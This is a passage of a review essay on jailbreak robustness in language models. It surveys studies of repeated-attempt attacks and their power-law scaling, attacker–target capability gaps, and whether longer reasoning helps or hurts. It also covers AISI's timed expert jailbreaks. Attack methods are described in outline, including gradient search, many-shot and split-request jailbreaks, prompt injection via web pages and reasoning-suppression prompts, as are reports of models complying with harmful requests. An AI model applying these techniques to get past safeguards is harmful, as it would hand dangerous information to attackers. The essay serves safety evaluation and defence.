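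Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding a model only for correct answers may make it less likely to refuse. They did not test either explanation. The developers' own safety scores changed much less. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest Tulu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 87.7 on six safety tests after the supervised stage, 85.5 after preference training and 86.7 at the end. That average would give a developer little reason to suspect a large loss of robustness, though the two results are for models of very different sizes.

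Other models show a similar pattern on plain requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at different stages of training. On one benchmark, the standard version gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of harmful requests after supervised training and 9.8% at the end of training. On another, the rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%.

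How many refusals a model loses in later training may depend on what it was trained on earlier. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on safety-related text at the end of pretraining and the other on ordinary web text. Both then went through the same supervised and preference training. The version trained on safety-related text refused slightly less often after the supervised stage, but it lost fewer of its refusals during preference training and ended up refusing more.

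Safety training can make some attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training raised the compute needed for a 50% success rate from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations for rewriting attacks, and from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion for template attacks. But gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests to the retrained model, up from 36% for the original. The training had used attacks written in ordinary language, and gradient search produces strings that look nothing like ordinary language.

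### What a thousand tries can do

All of these attacks stopped after ten attempts, but software can make thousands. Even if each try has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 have about a 95% chance.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeated three attacks up to 1,000 times on each of 159 HarmBench requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini as targets. In three combinations of attack, model and judge, it took between 223 and 484 tries per request to jailbreak 95% of the requests. But one attack on GPT-4.1-mini still failed on about a quarter of requests after 1,000 tries. That attack had a higher success rate than another on a single try but a lower one by the fifteenth, so anyone comparing them on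 one try would have misjudged which was more dangerous.

The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe replies would give a perfectly safe model a measured attack success rate of 63% after 1,000 tries.

Rare failures can also add up in ordinary use, without a persistent attacker. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial but still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They could forecast such failures for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, by extrapolating from the requests most likely to produce the behaviour.

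### From exponentials to a power law

If each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p at 10%, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. Across a whole benchmark, however, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded usually falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, explains how both can be true. Requests differ in difficulty, and after many tries a few very hard ones dominate the average failure rate. Suppose p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k tries fail, is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100. The failure rate for each request falls exponentially with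 k, but the average follows very nearly a power law with an exponent of −1.

More generally, after k tries the attacker has broken most requests whose chance of success per try, p, is well above 1/k, while most of those with p below 1/k remain unbroken. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the share still unbroken. The exponent b therefore depends on how many nearly unbreakable requests there are. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this pattern near p = 0.

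The explanation was checked against existing results for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. On individual requests, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of tries, as expected. The average failure rate across requests followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. The attack broke every request to that model within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average's decline, and it fell faster than any power law.

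This lets researchers forecast the results of long attacks from short ones. Feng and colleagues estimated the spread of p from 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate directly gave an error of 12.04 points, because that method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable when its true p might be 1 in 500.

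### The dispute over the law

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed power law. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, which leads to a constant exponent. Biroli assumes instead that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests, so the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls faster and faster as the attack goes on. In Biroli's experiments, the exponent b was about 0.1 at 2 tries and rose above 2 after a few hundred.

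Biroli fitted the rival formulas to attacks of up to 100 tries on two Qwen2.5 models, then compared their predictions for attacks of up to 10,000 tries. In predicting the share not yet jailbroken, Biroli's formula was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A developer who fits a fixed power law to a short test would therefore tend to underestimate how often a long attack succeeds.

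Researchers also disagree about what happens at the end of the curve. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that under strong attacks, the failure rate on some models eventually falls exponentially. They attribute this to the attack giving even the hardest requests some minimum chance of success. On a stronger GPT model, the curve stayed close to a power law.

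Biroli thinks the exponential ending comes from the size of the benchmark. Once only the hardest of 400 requests remains, the average follows that one request, which fails exponentially. Smaller random samples of requests reached this point sooner, as this explanation predicts. That result doesn't rule out the other account, since a stronger attack would also reach the hardest request sooner.

Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In a sample of replies from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts that a reply was harmful. Biroli repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge, whose verdicts people agreed with 79% of the time, and the formula still predicted better than its rivals. The fits also can't show conclusively how model size affects repeated attempts, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each model.

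### What a lower success rate is worth

The law for the average hardly matters to an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. If each try succeeds with probability p, an even chance of success takes about 0.69/p tries, which is 69 tries when p is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Safety training that cuts p tenfold therefore means the attacker needs ten times as many tries. Adding ten bits to an encryption key makes an exhaustive search about a thousand times as long, and a developer would have to cut p a thousandfold to get the same effect from refusals.

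Two models with the same low average jailbreak rate can also pose very different risks. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every request, while another always fails on 1 request in 100 and never on the rest. Both have a single-try success rate of 1%. But after 1,000 tries on each request, the attacker has jailbroken the first model on almost every request and the second on only 1% of them. Testing each request once can't distinguish the two models, whatever their sizes.

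The benefit of a lower success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a provider closes an account after 20 attempts, cutting the success rate per attempt, p, from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of success per account from 18% to 2%. An attacker who can keep opening accounts loses only time and money when one is closed, and an attacker who has downloaded the model faces no provider limit on attempts.

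## Does a more capable model resist a less capable attacker?

Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* that when one language model tries to jailbreak another, success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The study gives good evidence that capable models make better attackers, but it can't show that a target's own capability protects it, because the more capable targets were also newer and had more safety training.

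### More than 600 pairs of models

Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, often on behalf of its developer. Panfilov and colleagues had language models play this role. In each test, an attacker model tried to talk a target model into answering a harmful request. The attackers were versions that would not refuse the job, so a failed attack suggested a lack of skill rather than unwillingness.

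The study covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs in its first version and more than 600 in its revised version, which has 29 targets and 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its test score. Attackers that scored higher on the test's social science questions also tended to succeed more often, which may mean that a model that understands people better is also better at persuading another model.

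Panfilov and colleagues also measured the success rate of the most successful attacker against each target. This rate fell as the target's capability rose, and capability accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83). This excludes four early Llama models, which were much harder to jailbreak than their low capability scores predicted.

### The capability gap

To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues defined a capability gap between attacker and target. If the attacker answers a share a of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and the target a share t, the gap is the difference in log-odds:

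gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

If an attacker scores 0.62 and its target scores 0.45, their log-odds are 0.49 and −0.20, a gap of 0.69. This means the attacker's odds of getting a question right are about twice the target's. With the roles reversed, the gap would be −0.69. The same 17-point lead produces a larger gap near the top of the scale, where scores of 0.98 and 0.81 give a gap of 2.44.

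The attacker's success rate followed an S-shaped curve as its capability rose relative to the target's. An attacker far less capable than its target almost always fails, and a slight improvement helps it little. In the middle of the curve, the same improvement brings many more successes. The curve flattens again at the top, where the attacker succeeds nearly every time.

The researchers fitted the curve to each target separately, which limits what the gap can explain. For a single target, t is constant, so the gap changes only with the attacker's score. Plotting success against the gap instead of the attacker's score therefore just shifts the curve sideways. The target's capability matters only if the curves for different targets line up when plotted against the gap. The fall in worst-case success suggests that they roughly line up, although the four Llama models show that this sometimes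 fails.

A study of model size has a similar problem. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025) reports more than 6,000 conversations between attacker and target models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Replies tended to be more harmful when the attacker was larger relative to the target, with a correlation of 0.51 between average harmfulness and the logarithm of the attacker's size divided by the target's.

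That logarithm is the attacker's log size minus the target's. If harm depended only on the attacker's size, and attackers and targets covered the same range of sizes, the correlation with the ratio could be as high as 0.71. So a correlation of 0.51 doesn't show that the target's size mattered. Average harm varied more between attackers (variance 0.18) than between targets (0.10).

### The forecast for human testers

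Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They treated a human as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. The gap between this human and the target is 1.69 when the target scores 0.62, 0.79 when it scores 0.80, zero at 0.898, and −0.77 at 0.95. The human's predicted success therefore falls as targets improve, even though the human's skill stays the same. If the forecast is right, unaided people will find fewer weaknesses as models improve, and their failure to find any will be weaker evidence that a model could resist a capable AI attacker.

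No people took part in the experiments, so the forecast assumes that a curve fitted to language models also describes humans. The human score of 0.898 is also doubtful, because that figure is usually quoted for experts on MMLU, the older and easier test from which MMLU-Pro was developed. An exam score also leaves out much of what human attackers do. They share jailbreaks that work and can spend weeks on one target. They can also use AI models as assistants, in which case their ability isn't fixed.

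Some evidence from 2026 fits the forecast. Wallace and colleagues compared people with GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained, on prompt injection scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target, so some of the advantage comes from practice rather than greater ability.

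When Wallace and colleagues replayed the humans' attacks on the newer GPT-5.6, none of them worked. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the new model, which weakens this as evidence of its robustness. The researchers also caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never produces.

AI attackers also become more capable, so the curve doesn't support the stronger prediction, made by a few forecasters, that AI systems will become impossible to jailbreak.

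### Capability or safety training?

The fall in worst-case success could come from capability or from the heavier safety training of newer models. The study could not separate the two because it had no set of models that differed in capability but had equally good safety training.

The four Llama models are the best evidence that training can matter more than capability, because they were robust without being capable. By contrast, the last stage of Tulu 3's training, which rewards correct answers, made template attacks more successful. The UK AI Security Institute has also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness among the models it tests.

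Results from GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6 is probably only somewhat more capable than its attacker, which would put the pair on the steep part of the curve. But after GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in scenarios like those in the human comparison. These attempts were prompt injections. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, so the same training might protect a model less well against those.

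The worst-case measure is also limited by which attackers are available. If a target is more capable than every attacker in the pool, its low failure rate may mean that it is hard to jailbreak, or only that nobody has yet tried with a good enough attacker. The gap theory implies the second explanation.

The study also left out attacks that don't depend on a capable attacker, such as gradient-based search and many-shot jailbreaking. Neither has an MMLU-Pro score, so the curve can't predict how well a capable model will resist them. The larger Claude 2.0 models were more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

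### What newer attackers add

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports the clearest test with unmodified commercial models. Four reasoning models tried to get nine target models to comply with 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. Three AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

| Role | Model | Requests with the highest harm score |
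|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 13% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

A request counts toward an attacker's figure if any of the nine targets complied, and toward a target's figure if any of the four attackers succeeded. The paper's headline success rate of 97% uses an even looser standard, counting a request if any of the 36 pairings succeeded, so it doesn't describe the risk to any one model.

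In a control experiment on ten of the requests, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker. Only 4 of the 900 replies it drew got the highest score. This agrees with the finding that more capable models attack better. The reasoning models' ability to jailbreak others of their own generation, where the capability gap is small, also fits that finding.

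The rest of the table fits the curve less well. Qwen3 235B does well on ordinary tests but was a poor attacker, because it kept revealing its tactics to the target and sometimes lost track of its role as the attacker. Among the targets, Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks far better than DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and generally scores higher. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted attacks so much better than the other recent models that general capability probably doesn't explain the difference.

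An attacker model's willingness to attack matters as well as its skill. Nathanson and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.93 between how often an attacker refused to take part and how much harm it elicited from its targets. A developer can therefore reduce the danger from a capable model by training it not to attack others, as long as users can't undo that training.

Practice at attacking can also raise a model's success rate far more than a general test would predict. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to jailbreak other AI agents. On the hardest tasks, which it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 1.7% to 67.0%, and the average number of attempts needed for a first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. There is little reason to expect this training to improve a model's exam answers, so the capability gap would have stayed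 about the same while the attack became roughly 40 times as successful.

Another test by Wallace and colleagues provides a similar comparison on a larger scale. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the difference comes from its later training, which was mostly practice at attacking.

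AI systems can also improve the attacks that the curve leaves out. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI coding agents that developed new attack algorithms that use a target's parameters. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open model that checks content against safety rules, the best algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, compared with fewer than 50% for existing methods with the same compute budget. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, success rose from 82% to 100%. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models. Anyone with enough compute and a copy of the target can then run such an algorithm, however limited their own ability, so the capability gap between target and attacker no longer applies.

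### Why released models become less safe

A model's parameters stay the same after release unless its developer updates it, but the attackers it faces keep improving. Suppose a target scores 0.62 and the best attacker available at its release scores 0.45. The gap is −0.69. Two years later, an attacker that scores 0.80 is available, and the gap is 0.90. If the log-odds of success were twice the gap (an invented slope), the success rate would rise from 20% to 86%.

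An attack success rate measured at release therefore goes out of date. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models increase the risk to existing systems, because anyone can download one and use it to attack them. Hagendorff and colleagues call the effect "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can weaken the safeguards of earlier ones.

OpenAI's experiments show this effect fairly directly. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other and saved copies of both at successive stages. They then tested the saved attackers against the frozen copies of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every copy. The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several released models. These attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

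A provider that runs a model on its own servers can defend it against jailbreaks without retraining it. Hagendorff and colleagues tested adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages then led to a jailbreak. They did not measure how many harmless requests the instruction made the target refuse, and the attacker had no chance to learn to get around it.

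Providers can also keep attacking their own models with the newest methods. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue automated testing throughout deployment. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so it can try to fix weaknesses before outsiders have an equally good attacker. Neither continued testing nor an added instruction protects copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

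## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to jailbreak?

Longer reasoning usually helps a model follow a clear rule when someone tries to make it break that rule. The benefit is smaller and less reliable against harmful requests, and some models with weak safety training comply with them more often when they reason.

Unlike the other kinds of scale, inference-time compute leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes using thousands of tokens, before it replies. A provider can adjust the amount of compute for each request, so it could use more on requests that look risky.

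Longer reasoning before a reply might improve robustness by letting the model work out what the user wants, recall the relevant rule and decide whether answering would break it. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that answers immediately has little chance to change course.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) claim in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that inference-time compute helps a model only with applying rules to unfamiliar cases. In their account, someone still has to write the rules, and the model has to know them and tell instructions apart from other text in its prompt. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time to think but doesn't write the law.

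### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They increased inference-time compute using the same setting that improves answers to ordinary questions. They didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

The simplest tests used arithmetic and other math problems. The researchers told the model to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there. Depending on the test, the attack succeeded if the model answered with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These tasks are artificial, but they leave no doubt about whether an attack worked.

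Many-shot attacks on these problems worked better as they got longer, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In the times-seven version, the success rate rose before it fell, probably because a model that reasoned very little couldn't work out the pattern the attacker wanted it to follow.

In a more realistic test, the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It also helped in nearly all tests of a much stronger attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing tokens inside the model. But a large enough attack of this kind still worked well at the highest level of reasoning tested.

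### Harmful requests and ambiguous rules

The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another model rewrote the requests and learned from its failures, it found a successful jailbreak within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacking model usually removed any obvious sign of harmful intent, and a helpful reply to the reworded request might not have broken OpenAI's rules. The automatic judge still counted the attack as a success if the reply was useful for the original request. In one such case, the model had described in general terms how people plagiarise academic work.

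This explanation is plausible, since borderline requests have distorted other jailbreak tests too. But it is only partly reassuring, because information can help an attacker even if the reply broke no rule, and a model can't fix gaps in its rules by applying them more carefully.

The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from 40 testers who attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They looked for 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of reasoning. The researchers then tried each attack at the other four.

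| Level of reasoning | Success rate of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real improvement, but a persistent attacker can easily make 23 attempts. With only 20 successes per level, chance may explain some of the differences. Reasoning beyond the third level gave almost no further protection against attacks found at other levels.

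### Too little reasoning, or too much

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this. It made attacks on o1-mini much more successful but had less effect on o1-preview, the larger model. A provider could defend against this by flagging replies that follow unusually little reasoning.

At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops, a failure they call "nerd sniping". But the most confusing attacks may have both lengthened the reasoning and been more likely to succeed, in which case cutting the reasoning short might not have helped.

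### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but many open models show theirs. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off when it reached the set length and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

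Longer reasoning also helped small models resist some attacks when only their final replies were judged. Raising the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of prompt injections that the model QwQ-32B resisted from about 35% to 75%. It also resisted more attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, up from about 60% to 80%. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every budget.

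Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped models resist prompt injection and protect secrets because the prompt included the relevant rule. OpenAI also found the clearest gains on tasks with an explicit rule.

They then searched the reasoning itself for forbidden content, whatever the final reply contained. By this measure, more reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's score against prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

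Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reveal something forbidden. Suppose each token of reasoning independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^L, the same formula as for repeated attacks. This is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The real risk will vary from token to token, because reasoning that reaches a refusal early may contain nothing harmful afterwards. But a longer chain of reasoning includes everything in its first part, so continuing can add forbidden content but can't remove any. The reversal therefore comes partly from the measure itself, and doesn't mean that the final replies became less safe.

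With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's final output, so forbidden text in the reasoning does little harm. But if the attacker wants a secret or dangerous instructions, reading them in the reasoning is as useful as reading them in the reply.

Some risk remains even when the reasoning is hidden. Some models can use tools, such as a search engine or email, while they reason, so a bad step can do damage before the final reply. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in every case with 100 reasoning tokens but in about 87% with 8,000. Attackers can also trick models into revealing hidden reasoning. Participants in a public competition did so at least ten times with each of the two o1 models, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

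### Do robust models gain more from reasoning?

Reasoning gave OpenAI's models much less protection against altered images. On one set of attacked photographs, even the largest amount of reasoning tested lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, in which extra inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model already trained to withstand attacks should then gain more from reasoning than a less robust one.

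The idea is that a model can apply a rule only to an input it still understands. In one example, a model with no adversarial training described an adversarially altered picture of a water bird as a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only this description, named the wrong subject however much it reasoned, because the description didn't mention a bird.

McDonald and colleagues compared three related image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, an attacker used the model's parameters to alter the image until the model gave a wrong answer. The researchers increased inference-time compute by adding a rule against this to the prompt and repeating part of it five times. In a second experiment, they asked the models to classify 200 attacked photographs, with and without reasoning.

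| Model | Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, without and with the repeated rule | Accuracy on attacked photographs, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2, 7.4 | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7, 9.2 | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4, 63.2 | 62.0%, 73.0% |

The first experiment supports the hypothesis well, since repeating the rule made the most robust model about 2.5 times as hard to attack and barely helped the weakest. But repeating a rule in the prompt is not the same as reasoning about it. The second experiment did use reasoning, but its evidence is weaker because the most robust model gained 11 percentage points and the weakest 6.5, a difference of only nine photographs.

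Size didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training. Reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter model's from 13.0% to 18.0%. These two models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

McDonald and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Extra reasoning helped it substantially only after they had trained its image-reading component against attacks. But the versions whose training put the most weight on resisting attacks gained less than some others, perhaps because training had already captured most of the available improvement.

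All of these attacks altered images, which can stop a model from recognizing what the images show. Most text jailbreaks leave the request readable, so reasoning may help a model with no adversarial training more against them than against image attacks.

### When there is something to work out

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear benefit from longer reasoning against harmful requests. The researchers split harmful requests into pieces and spread them through a long document, so the model saw the harmful purpose only if it put the pieces together. When the document contained the same requests whole, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b avoided fulfilling at least 98% of them at its default setting.

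With documents of 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b did not fulfill the split requests 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the surrounding text, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%. The judge counted only complete answers as failures, so the share of safe replies may be lower.

Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning of a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, with documents of 16,000 tokens. The model failed to recognise the harmful purpose and complied in 73% of cases at low effort, compared with 13% at high effort. This supports the idea that reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. However, in another 10% of cases at high effort, the model gave a warning and then complied.

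Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) are much more sceptical in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They tested gpt-oss-20b and three other open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted with 76% to 88% accuracy (chance is 50%) whether the model would eventually refuse. When they kept only the first fifth of the reasoning and generated eight replies from that point, the replies were usually consistent in whether they refused.

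Much of the apparent deliberation also had no measurable effect on refusal. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but in 71% to 92% of these switches, the chance of a refusal didn't change significantly.

For each of the four models, turning reasoning on changed the usual decision to answer or refuse on at most 30% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer in general, and the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, became more likely to refuse.

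The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can largely decide whether to answer before it reasons if the request's purpose is clear from the start, but not if it has to combine pieces of a long document to work out that purpose. Reasoning may therefore help most against attacks that hide what the attacker wants, and least against those that persuade the model to answer a request it already understands. Neither study tested this directly, and both measured the effect of reasoning only on open models.

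Results for newer commercial models mostly concern prompt injection, and the effects of longer reasoning are small. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a trained attacker succeeded on 19.4% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reported that with safeguards on, attempts to hijack the model's browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and 0% without it. Both rates are so low that the difference may not mean much.

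Reasoning may also help a model hold its position in a long conversation. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of the nine reasoning models tested did significantly better than ordinary chat models when a user kept pressing them, though misleading suggestions still worked on all nine.

### Reasoning doesn't replace safety training

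OpenAI's o1 experiments involved no adversarial training on the tasks tested, but the models had already had safety training. In the tests with harmful requests, Zaremba and colleagues relied on that training for the models' knowledge of the rules. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can do without safety training. A model needs to have learned the rules before more reasoning can help it apply them.

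Reasoning can even make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, tested three of DeepSeek's distilled models with reasoning on and off. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with 70.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when it reasoned and 3.1% when it didn't. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53.7% and 0.5%. Distilled models are trained to imitate a larger model's answers, which probably taught these ones to work towards a solution but not to consider whether they should give one.

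This seems to conflict with the flat results Wu and colleagues found on harmful requests. Part of the explanation may be that their smallest budget was 100 tokens. On one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, the success rate stayed high as reasoning fell from 1,024 tokens to 32, and dropped sharply only when there was almost no reasoning or none.

Turning reasoning off cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics test from 50.0% to 19.3%, so it isn't a practical fix. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to decide whether to refuse before it started reasoning. With reasoning on, the trained model complied with 3.4% of the harmful requests and scored 46.0% in mathematics, but it complied 24.4% of the time on a harder benchmark of jailbreaks.

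Other researchers have tried to improve the reasoning itself. In *RAPO* (2026), a small Qwen3 model devoted more of its reasoning to safety when it refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and less as attacks became more complex. Safety reasoning might lead to refusals, or a model that is going to refuse might just write more about safety. RAPO trains models to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request.

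When Ri and colleagues applied this method to Olmo-3-7B-Think, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. The training made the model more cautious, but not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the other defences they tested had a similar side effect.

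## Have frontier models become harder to jailbreak, and why?

The best-protected frontier systems became much harder to jailbreak between 2024 and late 2026, but some competing systems can still be jailbroken with attacks that anyone can find online. The difference seems to come mainly from how much effort developers put into safeguards. More capable models are somewhat more robust on average, but among frontier models the link is weak.

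### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known evidence of progress comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute timed experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They took 10 minutes on one leading system, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, they needed a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

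Even so, the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

Two systems are too few to establish a rate of progress, and the institute doesn't name them or say whether one company built both. A government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as "between model generations", which the comparison can't establish.

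The time also depends heavily on whether a working attack is already public. A developer could raise the time from minutes to hours by fixing one well-known weakness, even if the system is no better protected against new attacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, called expert time "a pretty rough metric". But Davies also said that the team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences, so seven hours of work by a more skilled team may understate the improvement.

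The team later needed a similar time, about six hours, to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article from May. Hacking may be harder to defend against than biological misuse, so the similar figure doesn't mean that progress had stopped.

### Why protection is so uneven

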